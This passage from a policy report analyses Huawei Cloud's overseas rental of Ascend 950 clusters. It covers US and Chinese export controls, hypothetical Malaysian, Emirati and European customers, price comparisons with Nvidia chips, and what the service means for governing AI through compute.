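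A second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter files certain reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a licence that an American competitor with a data centre in Malaysia doesn't need.

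The remote-access restriction targets American chips that serve Chinese companies, not the Chinese computing that Huawei sells to foreigners. BIS (2026) describes the aim as protecting access to American technology. A Thai company doesn't break the restriction by renting from Huawei Cloud, or by renting Nvidia chips for its own work.

The rule could still affect Huawei's foreign sales. Companies in the five countries may have to wait longer for their own Nvidia chips, which would give them a reason to consider other suppliers. Chinese companies that lose access to foreign data centres may also want more Ascend chips at home, leaving fewer for customers abroad. But the rule could also free some Nvidia capacity for local companies if data centres in Malaysia or Thailand have to give up large Chinese customers.

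### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of them and require permission for the other 26. AI accounts for 23 of the 40, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the AI entries include large models, agents and computing clusters.

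China's export controls on clusters start at 10,000 accelerators, according to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). They cover fast connections between chips, methods of keeping a training run going after a fault, and software that schedules communication. Huawei uses all three as selling points for the Ascend 950. 荣 writes that a Chinese company would need a licence to export the complete hardware and software plan for a centre of this size to the Middle East or Southeast Asia, or to transfer the source code of its management software.

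A single SuperPoD of 1,024 or 8,192 chips is below the threshold. A cluster of ten 1,024-chip SuperPoDs would just exceed it, with 10,240 chips.

The draft covers technology. It does not cover products made with that technology, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's published answers to reporters, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). 荣 likewise expects that Chinese companies can keep selling finished chips abroad, but not their designs. The distinction between product and technology is less clear for a large cluster, because Huawei would have to deliver engineering plans and software along with the servers. This may be why 荣 expects a complete centre to need a licence even though the chips in it do not.

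Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad would get automatic licences, which the ministry says would let them export almost as soon as they apply. This would suit Huawei Cloud's regions outside China.

China's commerce ministry says a company doesn't export large-model technology when foreigners use a restricted model through a programming interface, an app, a website or online software. This exemption covers the token sellers in Shantou and Huawei's Model-as-a-Service. It applies only to models, so it does not directly settle whether renting out a cluster is an export. The ministry's general test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A customer who sends in a program and receives its results gets none of Huawei's designs, so an ordinary rental should not count as an export. Huawei might need permission if it also gave the customer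 restricted source code.

A company that trains a model in China also needs to take the finished file home. By 荣's account, the draft restricts the core technology of models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten best. The Bangkok insurer's 70-billion-parameter model takes 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the first limit. A 1,024-chip cluster running at 30% of its peak would need more than ten years to reach it:

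10^26 ÷ (0.3 × 10^18) = 3.3 × 10^8 seconds

The draft also restricts exports of models trained on what Chinese law classes as "important data" and prohibits exports of those trained on "core data". These limits could affect a customer that adds Chinese data to its own training data, but would hardly matter to one training on Thai insurance claims.

The proposed licences are not yet in force, but since October 16 anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register first on the commerce ministry's website. This requirement will last until the final catalogue takes effect. For AICS, the exporter who must register would be Huawei, not its customer. A foreign buyer of a large cluster may still want to ask whether Huawei has registered the sale, because a delay at the ministry could hold up delivery and leave the buyer's building empty.

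### How the delivery routes compare

The two governments' rules favour different ways of delivering computing:

| Route | American guidance of May 2025 | China's draft controls |
|---|---|---|
| Servers sold to a foreign owner | The owner buys, stores and uses the chips | No licence for finished servers; probably one for a complete centre of 10,000 chips |
| Huawei Cloud region abroad | The customer may use the chips; local landlords and lenders may store or finance them | Automatic licence |
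| Servers in China | The customer may use the chips | Probably no licence if only results leave China |

A foreign company that owns Ascend servers faces the greatest risk under American rules, because nobody can dispute that it bought them. In a Huawei Cloud region, the buyer is Huawei, which is already on the Entity List and has less to lose. But cloud companies often rent space in other companies' buildings. Under BIS's broad reading, a Thai landlord who houses the servers might be storing them, and a local bank that pays for the installation might be financing them. If the servers are in China, no foreign company has to handle the hardware, and the customer's only problem under the guidance is the doubt about how it applies to rented computing.

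The November rule could make physical delivery riskier in the five listed countries. Its stated purpose is to protect American technology, but it requires a licence for chips that fall within a certain technical category and under American jurisdiction. BIS believes that Ascend chips probably meet both conditions. If it is right, a shipment of Ascend 950s from China to Malaysia now needs an American licence too. Huawei is unlikely to ask for one, but a Malaysian logistics company that also handles Nvidia servers would have to take seriously the possibility that the shipment needs one.

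### A Malaysian start-up

Suppose a start-up in Kuala Lumpur wants to adapt an open Chinese model to Malay and needs 64 accelerators for a month. It has Malaysian owners and no American customers.

For a foreign start-up that rents Ascend 950s from Huawei Cloud, the main American rule to consider is the May 2025 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS may regard the rental as a breach, but it has few ways to punish a company with no assets or staff in the United States. Its strongest option would be to deny the start-up American exports. That would be serious for most small companies because it could cut them off from Nvidia's chips and much American software. BIS is more likely to pursue a large buyer or a supplier than a customer with 64 chips, but the start-up would be depending on BIS's enforcement priorities, which give it no legal right to rent the chips.

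The November rule matters if the start-up prefers Nvidia. Because the start-up isn't American, a supplier now needs a licence to ship it advanced chips. The start-up can still rent them from an American cloud company without a licence, including in Malaysia. The restriction on remote access would affect it only if its ultimate parent were a Chinese company and it rented on a large scale. A Chinese investor with a small stake wouldn't make it a Chinese company under the headquarters test, but data centres have to check their customers' ownership and may ask about the stake.

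China's draft creates no obvious obstacle, since 64 chips are far below the threshold for clusters and published open-source models are exempt.

The start-up's future investors may be a bigger obstacle than either government. An American fund would probably ask which chips trained the model and might, on its lawyers' advice, decline to fund further rentals. The guidance doesn't address whether a model trained on an Ascend chip is also restricted. General Prohibition 10 applies to the item involved in the violation, which is the chip, so the model should be free to use once training ends. The start-up could reduce investors' doubts by keeping its training code portable and moving to Nvidia chips before it seeks American money. It would also have to consider the position of its own government, which withdrew its support for an Ascend project within a day in May 2025.

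### An Emirati state company

A state-owned company in Abu Dhabi wants a national computing centre with 10,000 accelerators, located in the UAE so that government data stays in the country.

A foreign customer that buys Ascend servers clearly falls under the American guidance as their buyer and user. State ownership is not a reliable defence. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act doesn't protect Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, from criminal prosecution.

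The larger danger is to the company's supply of American chips. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the rule restores earlier licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the United Arab Emirates, although the UAE isn't among the five countries that BIS added in November. Each large purchase from Nvidia therefore depends on American approval, and officials could count an Ascend cluster against the company. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. A state company with similar ambitions would probably face the same choice.

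The company could also break the November rule with its American chips. If it rented 760 or more H200s to a Chinese company, it would need a licence, even if it had bought the chips for Emirati customers. It would need to know who ultimately owns each tenant, including tenants that resell computing.

China's draft also matters most for this customer. A centre with 10,000 accelerators reaches the proposed threshold, so Huawei would probably need a Chinese licence to supply the complete design. If Huawei built and ran the centre itself, the licence should be automatic, but the Emirati company would give up the control it wanted from owning a centre. If the company bought 9,000 accelerators instead, it might avoid the threshold, unless the final version also counts later extensions. The ministries could also change the threshold before they issue the final version.

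Renting computing from China would avoid buying hardware, but it would mean sending government data abroad. The company might test the service on public data, though even that could damage its relations with the US government.

### A European bank with American business

A bank in Frankfurt has a branch in New York and clears payments in dollars. It wants a language model to summarise loan documents, and Huawei Cloud offers a good price.

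The export rules are the same as for the Malaysian start-up, but American authorities have far more power over the bank. They can fine its branch, question its staff and threaten its access to dollars. A saving on document processing is very small compared with these risks. The bank's lawyers would almost certainly reject a cluster rental, and would probably reject a token service unless the seller guaranteed in writing that no Ascend chip was involved.

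General Prohibition 10 concerns the Ascend chips, so the bank could still run an open Chinese model, such as one from DeepSeek, on Nvidia chips in Germany without raising this problem. Doing so would also keep its customers' documents in the European Union, whose rules on personal data and banks' technology suppliers would make a contract with a Chinese data centre difficult anyway.

The guidance also affects the bank as a lender, because financing a controlled item is one of the forbidden acts. In October 2024, BIS warned financial institutions that they could breach General Prohibition 10 by financing a transaction they knew involved a violation. A loan to a Malaysian company to buy Ascend servers would clearly be risky. An ordinary business loan to a company that rents Ascend chips is harder to judge, because the bank may not know how the borrower spends the money. A bank could ask large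 technology borrowers which accelerators they use and bar them from spending the loan on Ascend chips.

If the bank also has a branch in Shanghai, refusing Huawei Cloud's offer is risky too. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who carries out the American measures against Chinese chips, or helps to, may violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The bank can reduce this risk by refusing on grounds of data protection or price, if those are real reasons, and by not citing the American guidance in its reply. A loan contract that names Ascend chips makes the reason harder to hide. A clause requiring the borrower to comply with all applicable export laws would be less provocative, but both sides would have to decide whether renting an Ascend 950 breaks any of those laws.

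## The overseas launch and the dispute over its importance

Huawei Cloud opened the Ascend 950 service to foreign customers on the day it had promised but has published few of the terms a customer would need. TechNode's report of the launch gives no region, price, cluster size, chip version or customer name. Partly for that reason, people disagree widely about how much the launch matters.

### What Huawei disclosed

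| Term | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Where customers can buy | "overseas markets" | the list of countries or cloud regions |
| Where the machines are | nothing | whether they are in mainland China, Hong Kong or elsewhere |
| Cluster size | a 1,024-card system, and support for more than 100,000 cards | the smallest and largest clusters on offer abroad |
| Price | how a related service bills | the rate for an Ascend 950 |
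| Chip | Ascend 950 | 950PR, 950DT or both |
| Customers | no names | how many have signed up |

If any of the machines are outside mainland China, Hong Kong is the most likely place. In its international documentation, Huawei Cloud (2025) listed download addresses in Guiyang, in south-western China, and in Hong Kong for a package of Ascend software. A provider has little reason to keep such a package in a region without Ascend chips. But the package was for an older chip, so it doesn't show that Hong Kong has any 950s.

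AICS probably bills much like ModelArts, Huawei Cloud's platform for training and adapting models. According to Huawei Cloud's billing guide for ModelArts, *ModelArts计费说明* (2025), customers can pay by the hour after use or in advance by the month or year. The bill is the rate for one machine multiplied by the number of machines and the time. The guide predates the Ascend 950 and refers customers to an online calculator for the rates.

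The chip version is the most important gap for anyone who wants to train a model. Eric Xu told reporters at Huawei's September conference that the company had released the 950PR first, in modest numbers, according to *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (2026), a summary of the discussion from the news site 中国经济网. He said SuperPoDs with the 950DT, which Huawei intends mainly for training, were still in testing, and he expected volume supply at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

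That is hard to reconcile with Huawei's statement in the same week that Ascend 950 supernodes were already in commercial use at scale. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (罗夏, 2026) repeats this statement. Both could be true if most of the machines in use contain 950PRs. In that case, a foreign customer who signed up on November 30 may have found few 950DTs available. Anyone who needs the faster 950DT should make sure the contract specifies it.

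### What Xu said about foreign demand

At the same conference, Zhou promised to serve overseas markets "fully" from November 30, 华尔街见闻 reported. But Xu said Ascend was far from meeting demand in China, so Huawei had no plan for a full expansion abroad. He said a few countries badly needed the chips, and Huawei had run tests and supplied a very small quantity.

Zhou and Xu were probably talking about different things. Zhou was announcing a cloud service, which Huawei can open to everyone even if it runs on only a few machines, while Xu was answering a question about selling SuperPoDs abroad.

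A reporter also asked Xu about Malaysia's reported interest in a national AI system built on the older 910C. He replied that customers choose Huawei for geopolitical reasons and because they want more than one supplier. He said every company has to remove risks to its long-term development, so Ascend is bound to be an option for all of them, even though it still trails its competitors. Huawei's rule is to first supply Chinese customers whose needs are urgent. Abroad, it serves the few customers who can't buy elsewhere or insist on a second choice.

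IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026), a Swiss trade report based on an article in The Register, describes demand as strongest in Southeast Asia and the United Arab Emirates. The summary of Xu's answers doesn't support this, since Malaysia comes up only in the reporter's question and the UAE isn't mentioned. The claim is plausible for the UAE, whose large buyers need American approval for Nvidia chips, but nobody has published an order or a customer count to support it.

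The Straits Times lists Malaysia and Egypt among the markets Huawei was exploring in September. *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026) reports a plan to launch the chips in South Korea in the last quarter of 2026. South Korea would be a surprising customer because it is an American ally. These reports describe Huawei's intentions, which are weaker evidence of demand than sales would be.

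### What rivals offer

Alibaba Cloud is the closest Chinese competitor. Since August it has rented out a supernode of 64 Zhenwu M890 chips, which Alibaba designs. TechRadar reports that the machines are in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, that only domestic users can rent them and that Alibaba publishes no price. Alibaba's Nvidia chips are also hard to get abroad. *Alibaba Cloud*, a SemiAnalysis review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, found that its H100s and B200s were not readily available for testing in most public regions. Huawei therefore seems to be ahead of Alibaba in renting Chinese supernodes to foreign customers, and its main competitors abroad are the many clouds that rent out Nvidia chips.

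Those clouds often publish their prices. On November 12, Spheron, which rents out Nvidia chips, listed the H200 at $3.35 an hour, the B200 at $5.22 and the B300 at $6.78 (Spheron, 2026). The H200 and B200 prices are spot rates, which are usually low because the seller can take the machine back at short notice.

These prices allow an estimate of what Huawei could charge. In the earlier example with a 37-gigabyte model, a 96-gigabyte 950DT served 59 users at about 42 tokens a second each. The table shows how many users each Nvidia chip could serve at that speed, and the hourly price at which a 950DT would match that chip's cost per token. The last column makes the same comparison for training, using peak FP8 speed.

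| Nvidia chip | Price an hour | Users at 42 tokens a second | Equivalent 950DT price, generating text | Equivalent 950DT price, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $3.35 | 78 | $2.53 | $1.56 |
| B200 | $5.22 | 155 | $1.99 | $1.07 |
| B300 | $6.78 | 155 | $2.58 | $1.39 |

Over four years, a 950DT bought at September's price costs about $1.19 an hour, including electricity. Huawei could therefore cover that cost while matching the B200's price for generating text if its chips were in use at least 60% of the time, though this excludes buildings, networks and staff. To match the B200's price for training, Huawei would have to charge less than the cost of the chip and its electricity. Huawei pays less than the market price for its own chips, but it could have sold each chip it rents cheaply abroad for 250,000 yuan in China.

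These comparisons use theoretical peaks, and the 950's fast links could make it more competitive on mixture-of-experts models. Still, the comparisons suggest that foreign customers have more to gain from running models on AICS than from training them there, unless Huawei accepts losses to attract them.

The saving also has to cover the cost of moving software. The Bangkok insurer's training run would take about 173,000 hours of B200 time at 30% of peak, which costs roughly $900,000 at Spheron's price. If Huawei charged a fifth less, the insurer would save $180,000, enough to pay five engineers $9,000 a month for four months. A team that ran into the kind of faults Yu found in 2026 could easily use up that time.

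### Huang's comparison with the H200

Jensen Huang has compared the Ascend 950 with Nvidia's H200, according to the headline of *Huawei is now renting out its most advanced GPU clusters* (Amir, 2026). The headline doesn't specify the basis of the comparison, which matters because the chips are fairly close for generating text but far apart for training.

It is also unclear whether Huang was still Nvidia's chief executive when he made the comparison. Amir's headline of December 9 calls him the chief executive, but Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, published on November 16, calls him the former chief executive. He may have made the comparison before he left, so it may not reflect Nvidia's current position.

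Huang's view of Huawei has long been part of an argument about export policy. If Huawei already makes a chip as good as the H200, the argument goes, banning H200 sales to China protects little and makes Nvidia lose its customers. This argument is incomplete because a country's computing power depends on the number of chips as well as their quality. One 950DT may be nearly as useful as an H200 for some work, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of them in 2026.

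### Four views of the launch

Huawei argues that buyers want an alternative supplier, even if it isn't the best one. A company with a single supplier has to accept that supplier's prices and delivery times, and the rules of its government. Since November, companies in Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries have faced new American licence requirements for advanced chips, often because of risks that other companies created. For them, a tested second supplier is useful even if they rarely use it, because it strengthens their position in negotiations with the first.

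Huawei also has existing cloud customers outside China to whom it can sell the service. In Thailand, its cloud business serves more than 40 government agencies and thousands of companies and ranks third by revenue in the market for rented computing infrastructure, according to a company press release published by AAP.

Nvidia argues instead that American restrictions create the competitor they are supposed to hold back. In August 2026 it warned investors that its difficulty selling to Chinese data centres was helping competitors win customers and developers, 罗夏 reports. The developers may matter more in the long run. When a company moves to Ascend because it has no choice, its engineers fix faults in Huawei's software, and later customers in places such as Bangkok or São Paulo benefit. On this view, the overseas service is the result of several years in which Chinese companies used Huawei's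 products and helped improve them.

Sceptics such as McGuire reply that Huawei has too few chips to matter abroad, even if its chips are good and its foreign customers are real. They argue that Washington can safely ignore a service with a few thousand accelerators when Nvidia makes millions a year. If officials relax the rules out of fear of Huawei's exports, they say, the US will give up an advantage to prevent something that Huawei can't do yet.

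People who worry about computing beyond American control are concerned less with the average customer than with the few the United States most wants to exclude. IT Reseller mentions speculation that Russia could benefit, because sanctions cut it off from American AI chips and it has good relations with China, but names no Russian customer. Renting would suit such a customer because no hardware crosses a border for customs officers to stop, and a company in a third country could sign the contract. A single 1,024-chip SuperPoD has the peak FP8 speed of about 475 H200s, which is small by the standards of leading laboratories but enough to adapt an open model for military planning or propaganda.

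### Where the evidence bears on them

**Spare chips.** Xu's remarks are the best evidence for the sceptics, because he had good reason to make Huawei's foreign business sound larger. He also said that clusters on the scale of 256,000 cards were being deployed and tested. A cluster that size would need the equivalent of 80% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026, although Huawei may fill it over several years. Richard Yu (余承东), another senior Huawei executive, has said that China's advanced chip factories can't make enough chips for both phones and AI, according to 罗夏. Xu expects global supply to catch up with demand around 2029, and China's supply perhaps somewhat later.

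Foreign buyers may still want an alternative, as Huawei claims, but the shortage makes Huawei an unreliable backup supplier. In a worldwide shortage, it would serve its Chinese customers first. The shortage also means that Huawei has gained few foreign sales from American restrictions so far. It limits how much computing a sanctioned state could rent, though such a customer might need only one machine.

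Huawei has published no rate, so nobody outside its customer base can determine the cost per token. A price below about $2 an hour for a 950DT would support both Huawei's and Nvidia's positions, because foreign companies would have a commercial reason to switch. A price of $4 would suggest that most customers are paying for independence. We can infer little about sanctioned customers from the price, because they would pay more than the market rate if they had no other source.

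**Willingness to port software.** Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, told reporters at the September discussion that software had been a huge barrier only two years earlier. He said leading laboratories now depend less on CUDA because they write very large custom kernels in new programming languages, and that Huawei is close to parity. Liao was promoting the product, but DeepSeek has since given his claim some support by releasing versions of its calculation tools for Ascend, including a matrix-multiplication library called DeepGEMM-Ascend. These versions let developers use the same Python interface for Nvidia and Huawei chips.

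Such tools are most helpful to laboratories with expert programmers. An ordinary company still has to test its whole system, as Yu's silent output errors show. If porting becomes easy, Huawei's service becomes a more realistic alternative, and Nvidia's warning about developers looks right. But easy porting would also let customers who moved to Ascend because of a shortage move back.

Nvidia's own results complicate its argument. In the quarter that ended on July 26, its revenue rose 106% from a year earlier to $96.2 billion, with almost no sales in China. The H200s it shipped there under American licences brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue, and it failed to sell some of the chips that Washington had approved. Chinese policy is therefore part of the reason for the lost sales. Lifting every American restriction might not bring the customers back, because Beijing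 also wants them to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia's argument is stronger for countries such as Malaysia, where American licences are the main obstacle and the government has not told companies to avoid Nvidia.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not said whether renting an Ascend cluster counts as using the chips under its May 2025 guidance. If it said that renting does count and punished one well-known customer, Huawei would lose most buyers with American business, and fewer companies would be able to leave Nvidia. This would hardly affect the sceptics' argument, because Huawei could fill its few machines with Chinese users.

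Strict enforcement would have the least effect on the most worrying customers. A Russian military contractor has already lost legal access to American chips, so threatening to cut off that access would not deter it. Washington would have to put pressure on those who do business with the contractor instead. Since December 2023 it has been able to sanction foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's military industry, and a Chinese bank may value its access to dollars more than one cloud customer's payments. This pressure would work only if the bank or American intelligence could tell who is behind the cloud contract.

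### What it means for governing AI through computing

Some governments try to influence AI development by controlling access to computing. Training a very large model takes thousands of chips from a handful of manufacturers, and chips are easier to count and restrict than software or ideas. A government can limit who buys the chips, or it can require cloud companies to identify large customers and report what they train. Both methods depend on the government having authority over nearly everyone who can supply enough computing. The United States doesn't have that authority over Huawei Cloud, so it can't order the company to turn a customer away.

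Its present size limits the damage to such policies. China's draft export controls use 10^26 operations as one mark of a leading model. To complete that much training in 90 days at 30% of peak, a customer would need

10^26 ÷ (90 × 86,400 seconds) = 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second

1.3 × 10^19 ÷ (0.3 × 0.92 × 10^15) = about 47,000 chips

That is 15% of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026. A foreign customer couldn't rent that many without approval from Huawei's leadership and probably the Chinese government. So the service doesn't yet give foreign customers a way around American controls for the largest training runs unless the Chinese government wants to help them.

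Smaller uses are much harder to control. One SuperPoD can train a 70-billion-parameter model in about a month, and a few chips can run a capable open model that someone else trained. Limits on computing were already a weak control on such uses because open models run on many kinds of hardware, including older Nvidia chips, and Huawei's service weakens those limits slightly more.

Renting out servers is still easier to govern than selling them. Once Huawei ships a server, its owner can resell it or use it for anything. If Huawei rents it out instead, it knows which account is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and it can end the service in seconds. If China and the United States ever agreed on limits for dangerous training runs, Huawei Cloud could apply them to its foreign customers without on-site inspections in Kuala Lumpur. Governments that want such an agreement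 might therefore prefer that Huawei export computing as a service rather than as hardware.

There is little sign that China will agree to slow down soon. When reporters asked Xu in September about American laboratories' calls to do so, he said that people in China may not feel the risks of AI as strongly because its developers have less computing power. He thought China still had to move faster, but that it might come to agree with the leading American laboratories once people there felt those risks themselves. Until then, an American limit on computing would mainly restrict companies that need American chips, and it would affect fewer of them as Huawei made more clusters available to customers abroad.
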